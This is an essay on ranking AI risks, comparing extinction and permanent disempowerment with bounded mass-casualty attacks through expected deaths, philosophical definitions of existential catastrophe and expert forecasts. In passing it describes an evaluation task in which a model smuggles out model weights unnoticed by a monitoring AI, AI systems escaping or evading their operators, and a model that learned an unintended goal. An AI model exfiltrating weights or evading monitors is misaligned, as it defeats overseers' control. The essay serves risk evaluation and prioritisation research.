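# Should AI risks that could end humanity's future outrank those that could only kill many people?

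## What does a death toll leave out when AI risks are ranked?

People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for danger have to decide which harms to study first. An AI system might help a terrorist group make a chemical weapon and kill thousands of people. Some researchers also fear that AI systems could permanently escape human control, leading to human extinction or a world in which people survive but have no say in their future. Some philosophers hold that extinction is far worse than its death toll, because it would also prevent all the lives and achievements that would have come later. This lost-future argument might justify giving a risk of extinction priority over another risk with the same expected number of deaths. Critics answer that such reasoning draws attention away from harms that are nearer and easier to measure.

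### Why evaluators have to choose

Evaluators divide their work into risk domains, which are classes of harm that they study together, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control, ranges from a lapse that people can correct to a permanent condition. *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the institute's six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

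The main tool in most domains is the dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm. These tests take a lot of work to build. To study autonomous systems, AISI's researchers take a broad ability that could lead to a failure of control, such as an AI system copying itself across the internet, and split it into smaller abilities. They graph how these depend on one another and write tasks for each, often with mock websites and networks for the system to act on. Their self-replication test has 50 tasks. In one, the system has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI model noticing. For cyber misuse, the institute has built more than 80 automated evaluations. Automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so teams of cyber and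 AI specialists also probe models by hand. Little of that expertise carries over to other domains, since someone who can judge a network attack usually cannot judge a recipe for a nerve agent.

Running the tests costs money too. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on cheaper testing of AI agents, puts the cost of one pass through a set of software tasks at a few hundred dollars, and a development cycle may need dozens of passes. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) estimates that evaluation can easily account for 10% to 15% of what an organisation spends on running language models. Both figures are for ordinary performance testing. Tests for danger need the same computing power, as well as specialists.

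Access may be the tightest limit on evaluators outside the AI companies. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models released in 2025, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests. A team with one week can run the tests it already has, so what it can find depends largely on which domain it chose earlier.

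Even a well-funded evaluator has to choose which risks to prioritize. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and early access to leading models, and it examined more than 30 of them in its first two years of testing. The factors it uses to set priorities include the potential for severe and widespread harm, threats to national security, and how much the most advanced AI worsens a risk. None of these distinguishes between a disaster that humanity could not survive and one from which it would recover.

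### Counting expected deaths

A simple way to put different domains on one scale is to compare expected deaths: the probability of each outcome times its death toll, summed over outcomes. If outcome 1 has probability p₁ and kills d₁ people, outcome 2 has probability p₂ and kills d₂, and so on, then

expected deaths = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

If a domain has a 5% chance of an incident that kills 100 people and a 1% chance of one that kills 10,000, its expected death toll is 5 + 100 = 105. This figure is an average over possible outcomes rather than a forecast, since the most likely toll is zero.

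Suppose we compare two domains over the same year, with the world's population rounded to 8 billion. Domain A has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone. Domain B has an 8% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Otherwise, nobody dies in either domain.

- Domain A: 1/10,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 800 expected deaths.
- Domain B: 0.08 × 10,000 = 800 expected deaths.

The numbers are chosen only to produce an exact tie and describe no real domain. Domain B is bounded, meaning that its plausible worst direct outcome is a mass-casualty event from which humanity recovers. It also falls far below the threshold some writers set for catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for widespread harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, or 800 million people, with recovery still possible.

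An evaluator who considers only expected deaths has no reason to rank either A or B higher. Anyone who thinks A should come first needs to explain what makes its one terrible outcome different.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

The usual account starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). A risk is terminal if it annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, and endurable if they can recover or find ways to cope, even after great destruction. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would be endurable, as would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. Bostrom adds that an endurable risk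 can still be very serious, and may be terminal for a particular city or people.

Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defined existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020) solely as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia in which civilisation survives. Under both definitions, an existential catastrophe is roughly human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.

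The most discussed AI outcome short of extinction is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never regain control of their collective future. Grey and Segerie classify it as an existential risk, along with extinction and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

The meaning of "potential" is hard to settle. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the possible definitions, beginning with the simplest, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out some day in any case, if only because the universe will eventually become unable to support life, so the concern must be premature extinction. It also would not obviously be a loss if our descendants evolved into another species with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being. "Humanity" is therefore shorthand for intelligent,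 sentient life that began on Earth.

The repaired definition is still too narrow because it counts only extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, uses mass surveillance to prevent all rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. Under this definition, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the regime did most of the damage when it took power.

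Suppose instead that the regime is almost certain to last, with a 1% chance that people overthrow it. Greaves uses this case to test what "potential" might mean. If it means the best future that remains possible, the takeover has destroyed hardly any potential, since a free and flourishing future is still possible, which seems wrong. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the definition excludes many takeovers that are catastrophic because nobody expects humanity to act that well. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.

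Suppose immediate, painless extinction scores 0 and humanity's present prospects score 100. A future under the regime scores 4, and a successful revolt, which has a 1% chance, would restore the full 100. After the takeover, expected value is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 100, or just under 5. Humanity has lost about 95% of what it would lose by dying out, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even though escape is still possible. The fraction required is partly arbitrary. Greaves suggests 90% but also finds 50% reasonable.

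Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can also depend on when it is judged. Under an ex post definition, it counts if it did in fact cost humanity most of the value of its future. Awkwardly, people living under a new regime could not then know whether they had suffered an existential catastrophe, because a revolt might yet succeed. The definition may also cover trivial acts. If helping a stranger across the road leads, through accidents nobody could foresee, to a permanent dictatorship a century later, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange, though not absurd, and prefers an ex ante definition, which uses the probabilities that the evidence supports at the time.

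Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. If a dictatorship secretly uses AI to make itself permanent and the public finds out years later, the discovery is terrible news, but the takeover is the catastrophe because it caused the loss. The word "permanent" excludes a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people and life returns to normal after the sadist dies. Greaves does not claim that the arguments for these choices are conclusive.

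Most of this makes little difference to someone ranking AI risks. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect the rival definitions to agree much of the time. The definitions can disagree about a takeover that is probably but not certainly permanent, but such a takeover is worth preventing on either the ex ante or the ex post reading. In practice, an evaluator of loss-of-control risks has to ask both how likely an incident is and how likely it is that people could never reverse it.

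Greaves also points out that the definition uses extinction as its yardstick, so it assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad. This assumption follows naturally from the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. It follows less clearly from a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Views that put the relief of suffering far ahead of happiness may not support this assumption at all. Calling a risk existential describes it, but a separate argument is needed to show how much priority it deserves.

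### What the figure of 800 omits

Domain B's attack would leave 7,999,990,000 people alive to treat the injured and look after the bereaved, while domain A's outcome would leave nobody. A calculation of expected deaths reflects this difference only by multiplying a larger death toll by a smaller probability.

A death toll also leaves out people who have not been born yet. Ord points out that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions more generations. Nearly all of those generations would still be born after domain B's attack, but none would be born after domain A's. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the same difference by comparing a war that kills 99% of people with a war that kills everyone.

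A death toll also leaves out whether people could learn from a disaster and prevent the next one. If domain B's risk stayed at 8% a year, an attack would happen every twelve or thirteen years on average. Investigators could learn from each one how the attackers had used AI, and governments and companies could tighten their defences before the next. A domain A catastrophe could happen only once, so there would be no later one to prevent. Bostrom concluded that trial and error cannot work for existential risks and that people have to foresee them. But the lack of precedent also makes a figure such as 1 in 10 million very hard for evaluators to check.

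A death toll also leaves out permanent disempowerment. If domain A's 1 in 10 million outcome were instead a world in which everyone lives but no one can ever regain control from AI systems, its expected deaths would fall from 800 to 0. It would then rank last, below a domain with one expected death, and few people would accept that ranking without an argument.

Some of the harms that a death toll leaves out are reasons to rank domain B higher. An attack that kills 10,000 people would probably injure and frighten many more, and might leave part of a city unusable for years.

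An evaluator can account for what a death toll leaves out about extinction by using an existential weight, a number that multiplies the expected deaths from an existential catastrophe. A weight of 1 adds nothing and leaves domains A and B tied at 800, while a weight of 10 raises domain A's score to 8,000. No weight can raise the score for disempowerment as long as its death toll is zero, so that outcome first needs a value of its own. Any weight above 1 breaks an exact tie, so its size matters only when the expected deaths differ. If domain B's attack would kill 1 million people instead of 10,000, its expected deaths rise to 80,000, and domain A needs a weight of 100 to match it. AI companies and lawmakers already rank such risks, whether or not they state a number. They and the evaluators need to know whether the loss of all survivors, of later generations and of any chance to repair the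 damage justifies a weight above 1, and if so, how far above.

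## Do existential risks need extra weight to rank first?

Domains A and B tie at 800 expected deaths because the chance that A kills everyone is only 1 in 10 million a year. If the true chance is larger, A ranks first even without extra weight for existential risk. How much the weight matters therefore depends on how likely an existential catastrophe is and how much evaluators can do to prevent one.

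### When a weight changes the order

Let p be the probability that A's catastrophe happens this year, and let w be the existential weight. A's score is then w × p × 8,000,000,000. B's score stays at 800, because the weight does not apply to an attack from which humanity recovers. The two domains tie when

w × p × 8,000,000,000 = 800, which gives p = 1/(10,000,000 × w).

The break-even probability is 1 in 10 million divided by the weight. With a weight of 1, A ranks first if its probability is above 1 in 10 million. A weight of 10 lowers that threshold to 1 in 100 million, and a weight of 1,000 lowers it to 1 in 10 billion.

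A weight of 1,000 thus changes the order only if A's probability is between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 10 million. Below that range B ranks first despite the weight, and above it A ranks first even without the weight. If A's probability is 1%, it has 80 million expected deaths, 100,000 times as many as B. Someone who cares nothing for future generations would then still rank A first, as would someone who cares about little else.

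The deadlier B is, the more probable A must be to tie with it. In the version where B's attack kills 1 million people, an unweighted A needs a probability of 1 in 100,000 to tie.

### What an hour of work averts

An evaluator who ranks domains by total expected deaths can still waste time. If nothing evaluators do would change the chance of A, then hours spent on A save nobody, however many deaths are expected from it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly points out that a decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

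The better comparison is between one more hour on A and one more hour on B. Suppose an hour on A removes a fraction a of A's risk, and an hour on B removes a fraction b of B's. The expected deaths averted are

- on A: a × p × 8,000,000,000
- on B: b × 800

These are equal when b/a = 10,000,000 × p. The hour is better spent on B only if the share of B's risk it removes is more than 10,000,000 × p times the share of A's risk it would remove.

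| Chance of A in the year | Expected deaths in A | How many times as effective work on B must be to tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 0.1 |

An existential weight multiplies every number in the last column. For example, a weight of 10 raises the hurdle for B at 1 in 1 million from 10 to 100.

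Work on B is also limited, because removing all of B's risk would save only 800 lives in expectation. If A's probability is 1%, a programme that removes one part in 100,000 of A's risk would save just as many.

Work on B could well be more effective. If a model gives usable help with a nerve agent, a tester can demonstrate it today and the company can block those answers. A tester who studies loss of control often has to infer how a future system will behave from tests on a present one, and may find a problem without knowing how to fix it. It seems quite possible that work on B is 10 times as effective, and perhaps 100 times. For it to be 100,000 times as effective, work on loss of control would have to be close to useless. That may be true, but it is a claim about how well evaluation works, not about the value of the future.

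The limited evidence suggests no such gulf. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Its 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would lead to a catastrophe within five years, first with present practices and then with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate fell from 21% to 12%, a cut of a little over 40%. For misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend, it fell from about 17% to 9%, a cut of a little under 50%.

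These figures are for whole policy packages, which each expert may have imagined differently, and nobody has measured the effect of an hour of testing. The threshold for catastrophe was also low, at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions. A fix that prevents a disaster of that size may not prevent extinction. Still, anyone who thinks work on misalignment is thousands of times less effective has to explain why these experts saw almost no difference.

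### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The newest figures come from AI systems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". With no time limit set, the median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have written, and about 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

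For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances before 2030. If AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. In that faster scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe this deadly from any cause at 15% by 2100.

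Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, give lower estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that their average in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

Answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question from people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard University. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band.

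The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers the same question in a 2023 survey. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The 1,321 who received the question in this form gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Other respondents received a version limited to the next 100 years, or one that named human inability to control AI as the cause. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's leader Katja Grace, gives a median of 5% or 10% for each version.

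Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing of such questions promotes the existential view. Only 15% of those invited replied, so the sample may also be skewed. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of people who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5%. Worried enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but many of the answers came from people with no considered view.

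A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. Grace's impression is that this is common among AI researchers, though the evidence is anecdotal.

Groups disagreed most sharply in the oldest of these exercises, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", who have strong records on short-range questions. They had months to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

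The groups differ much less about smaller disasters. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Since superforecasters also expect serious harm from AI, the two groups seem to have disagreed in 2022 about how likely such harm was to reach extinction.

### What the estimates do to the ranking

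Even the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is far above the break-even point. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, it gives an annual chance of about 1 in 20,000, or 390,000 expected deaths a year, which is nearly 500 times domain B's total.

But B was an invented domain, and a real one might be much worse. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21% over five years. If each such catastrophe killed 1 million people, the expected toll would be 42,000 a year. This estimate is rough because a purely financial loss could also meet the threshold for catastrophe, and some attacks could kill many more than 1 million people. With these numbers, extinction still ranks first without any extra weight, but only by a factor of about nine. An evaluator who is ten times as effective against weapons as against extinction risk should then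 work on weapons, but even a modest existential weight would reverse that decision.

Estimates from surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment need a further correction, because people who survive under AI rule don't add to the death toll. Multiplying 5% by 8 billion therefore overstates expected deaths. Grace says the share of the 5% that is literal extinction is unclear and may be low. If that share were 1%, the chance of extinction would be 0.05%, and expected deaths would total 4 million. Spread over a century, that is 40,000 a year, still 50 times B's original 800 but slightly below the 42,000 for weapons and cyberattacks.

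A risk can rank high without threatening extinction. The lowest forecast in the 2026 panel was a 0.08% chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die by 2030. That is at least 640,000 expected deaths in under five years, even if every such catastrophe left billions of survivors. AI could cause these deaths by helping a terrorist or by escaping control, so an evaluator would have to decide which domain they belong to.

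### Counting only people alive now

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and these prices make it possible to estimate how much preventing a catastrophe is worth without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley do this for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

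The calculation starts from Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of 9 billion people gives each person a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Allowing for deaths from other causes, the calculation gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

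Next they propose a set of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
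3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and shrinks by 7% for each year of delay, its present value is $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans already alive, which leaves $517 billion.

Even that last figure exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

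The weakest step is the assumption that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This is a judgement unsupported by data. It has some room for error, because on the cautious assumptions the whole package would break even with a cut of about 0.06 points, or 0.08 if only living Americans count.

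AI accounts for a small part of the budget, at most $10 billion. On the same assumptions, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is roughly 1 in 2,000 per decade, so AI safety work would have to remove about 3% of that risk. Someone who puts the whole risk for the decade below 1 in 65,000 should reject the spending on those assumptions, even if the work would remove all of the risk.

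Cost-benefit analysis therefore also limits spending. On the cautious figures, cutting the risk by 0.1 points is worth $646 billion to Americans. An existential weight of 1,000 would raise that to $646 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on the lost-future argument for this reason. A government that followed it fully might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund them. They argue that most citizens would refuse and that a democratic government could not maintain such a policy. In their view, governments should instead fund what passes the ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens willingly pay for later generations. A contribution of $5 per American per year would provide $1.65 billion annually for refuges from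 which survivors could rebuild.

They also expect measures that pass the ordinary test to achieve most of the available reduction in existential risk. The best measures pass it, and later ones add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of spread would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. Wastewater monitoring that halves the chance of destruction would also cut it by half a point on its own, but by only a quarter of a point once the research is safer. Evaluators' hours should also bring diminishing returns, with the first team to study loss of control probably achieving more than the tenth.

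Nuclear war is where giving existential risks extra weight would change Shulman and Thornley's own priorities. Ord estimates a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century but only a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war, because humanity would probably recover. Measures against nuclear war are therefore better at saving living people than at protecting the distant future. With a fixed budget, giving existential risks much more weight would move money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics.

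### Can anyone know these probabilities?

All of this relies on probability estimates that some critics dispute. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

Forecasters can estimate some risks from past cases, as an insurer does from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. They can also reason from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, yet they can estimate the chance from the physics and from thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop, so forecasters rely on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the upper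 quartile of AI experts' estimates and the lower quartile of superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of at least 100.

A good track record cannot show that personal judgement of these risks is reliable either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports anything below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a 1 in 1 million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet the two would earn nearly identical scores because such events almost never happen. Reliably showing which was better would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. People who already fear AI may also be more likely to study it or take up forecasting, which would push estimates upwards without anyone noticing.

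The 2022 tournament's results so far don't show whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-range questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that superforecasters deserve more trust if anyone does, but they provide almost no evidence about anyone's skill at judging extinction risk.

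The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of expert. Grace describes a study in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A drop that large would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million, which is below domain A's break-even point. Grace knows of only one study with this result and doubts that it would hold up widely. If it did, the ranking of A and B would depend on how the survey question was asked.

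Grace's main reply to the sceptics is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that regulates a technology, or decides not to, is guessing how dangerous it is, and a rough guess from thousands of informed people may be better than an unstated one from whoever is in charge. Evaluators also guess when they plan their week. If they spend every hour on chemical weapons, they are making an assumption about loss of control, even if they don't write it down.

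Ranking also requires much less precision than the critics demand. To rank A above B on totals, an evaluator needs to know only that A's probability is above 1 in 10 million. Whether it is 0.01% or 10% doesn't change the order. Someone who thinks all such estimates are unreliable can't be confident that the probability is below 1 in 10 million, because that is also an estimate.

This reply could prove too much. Nobody can show that the chance of an alien invasion this year is below 1 in 10 million, but that is no reason for an evaluator to put aliens ahead of nerve agents. A risk should be on the list only if there is some evidence of a way it could happen, and for AI there is some. Shulman and Thornley describe a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the model still headed right. It had learned a different goal from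 the intended one, and its training had given no sign of this.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a chain in which a hazardous process has real effects, spreads, defeats attempts to stop it, becomes a catastrophe for civilisation, overcomes efforts to survive or recover, and ends in a permanent outcome. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. Because people live in many places and circumstances, some might be able to adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

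They give no probabilities, but the chain can show what a figure like 1 in 10 million would require. If a hazardous process is certain to begin, and each of the six steps is equally likely to follow from the one before, each step needs a probability of about 1 in 15. At 1 in 10 per step, the total is 1 in 1 million, and at 1 in 20 it is 1 in 64 million. Real steps need not be equally likely, some could happen together, and there are other routes to the same end. Still, a careful person could reach a number on either side of the break-even point without contradicting the evidence.

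Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to costly public policies that restrict people's freedom, such as limits on AI development. They argue that a government must justify such limits to its citizens and cannot do so with a guess. That standard seems right for a ban but too strict for a testing schedule, which restricts nobody's freedom. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their strongest point against evaluators is that a team that enters 5% into a spreadsheet will get a ranking that looks far more certain than it is. Repeating the calculation with 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million would show whether the ranking depends on the guess.

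### If the probability is very low

Some readers will think that the annual chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 1 million or less. At 1 in 1 million, A has 8,000 expected deaths a year and still exceeds the original B on totals. But B becomes the better use of an hour if work there is more than 10 times as effective, which is easy to believe. A would also fall behind on totals against a B with 42,000 expected deaths a year. Shulman and Thornley's method likewise supports only modest spending. Completely removing a 1 in 1 million risk over a decade would be worth about $650 million to Americans, which is enough to justify a good research programme but hardly enough to transform government spending.

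Loss of control matters even if the estimated chance of extinction is low, because it also includes failures that people can survive and correct. The 2026 panel's forecasters most often expected a major AI disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A test that reveals an AI system evading its operators could help prevent an accident at a power company as well as something worse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would be worthwhile even if existential risk were negligible, and some tests for loss of control probably meet that condition.

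If the probability is below 1 in 10 million, domain A can outrank the original B only with a weight above 1. The weight has to exceed 10 at 1 in 100 million and 1,000 at 1 in 10 billion. A reader whose estimate is near the low end has to decide whether to act on a chance that small at all, and whether the lives and achievements that extinction would prevent matter a thousand times as much as the deaths it would cause.

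## Why might extinction be worse than the deaths it involves?

The most discussed reason for an existential weight above 1 is the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Philosophers disagree about whether this loss can be bad, since those people would never exist to be deprived of anything.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The usual starting point is a comparison near the end of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). As The New York Review of Books recounts in a review of Ord's *The Precipice*, Parfit imagined three outcomes: world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. He asked which step is larger, from peace to the 99% war or from the 99% war to extinction. He guessed that most people would choose the first, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

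A count of deaths gives the opposite answer. With 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 7.92 billion and the second kills the remaining 80 million, so the first is 99 times as large. To reverse that, the lost-future argument needs five premises:

1. After a war that kills 99% of people, the survivors would recover, and nearly as many people would live in the future as if there had been peace.
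2. After a war that kills everyone, nobody would live in the future.
3. The future lives would be good on the whole.
4. An outcome is worse if it lacks good lives that people would otherwise have lived.
5. There would be so many of these lives that losing them all is worse than killing 99% of the people alive now.

It follows that the step from 99% to 100% is the larger one.

The argument needs premise 4 to show that going from 99% to 100% is a greater loss than going from 0 to 99%. Someone who rejects premise 4 can accept the first three premises and still see the second step as 80 million more deaths, which is terrible but far less than the 7.92 billion in the first. The argument also needs premise 5, because a short future would not be enough. If only 1 billion more people would ever have lived, the second step would mean the loss of about 1.08 billion lives, still fewer than the 7.92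 billion lost in the first.

Bostrom makes the same argument with numbers. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote his conservative estimate that humanity could still have at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people alive now. Bostrom also supports premise 3 by arguing that humanity will either destroy itself by misusing very powerful technology or use it to make life much better, so if people survive, they will probably live well. That leaves out lasting tyranny, which Bostrom's own definition of existential risk includes. He goes beyond Parfit's comparison of three outcomes and concludes that, with this much at stake, preventing extinction is of the highest moral importance.

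### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Two people might agree that a pandemic that ended humanity would be bad. One counts only the suffering and the 8 billion shortened lives, so the badness rises with each death and stops rising after the last. The other also counts the absence of everyone who would have lived later, so the badness increases sharply when the last human dies.

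The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines humanity going extinct without anyone dying early. Everyone takes a pill that improves their own life but makes them infertile, and humanity ends when the last person dies of old age. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, illustrates the case by giving each living person a well-being of 10 with the pill and 8 without it, so everyone who ever exists is better off. If everyone taking the pill would still be bad, the reason must lie in what comes afterwards. Roberts doubts that people can judge such an odd case reliably, since a world without babies would probably make many people miserable.

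The existential weight puts a price on being extinct, in units of the deaths. If w is the weight, then

w = 1 + (badness of being extinct ÷ badness of 8 billion deaths)

If being extinct is not bad in itself, w is 1, and domains A and B stay tied at 800. If it is as bad as all the deaths together, w is 2. Parfit judged the step from 99% of people dying to 100% to be greater than the step from 0% to 99%, which requires w to be above 1.98. For it to be "very much greater", w has to be far higher.

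### Is there a good future to lose?

Premise 1 is less secure than it looks because it depends on whether something limits population growth. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year. If shortages of land or food cap it at 8 billion, 80 million survivors need about 460 years to return to that number, which is a short delay in a long history. If nothing caps it, the survivors never catch up, because the population would also have kept growing without the war. Every later generation is then 1% of the size it would have been. In that case the war kills 99% of the people alive and prevents 99% of future people from existing, so Parfit's first step, from peace to a 99% war, is larger than his second, from that war to extinction.

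If population growth has no cap, a smaller disaster prevents future lives in proportion to the number of people it kills. Each of the 10,000 people who die in domain B's attack would have had as many descendants, on average, as each person who dies in domain A. Counting descendants therefore multiplies both scores by the same number, and the domains remain tied. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) ask *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* and answer "not in standard population models". However, uncapped growth is hard to believe over thousands of years, and premise 1 holds if there is a firm cap and the survivors recover.

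Premise 3 is a forecast. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that when Parfit returned to the subject late in life, he claimed only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Pessimists cite the way people treat animals, and some think the animals' suffering is so great and so likely to increase that human extinction might be desirable. If people ever build conscious machines, they might treat them just as badly.

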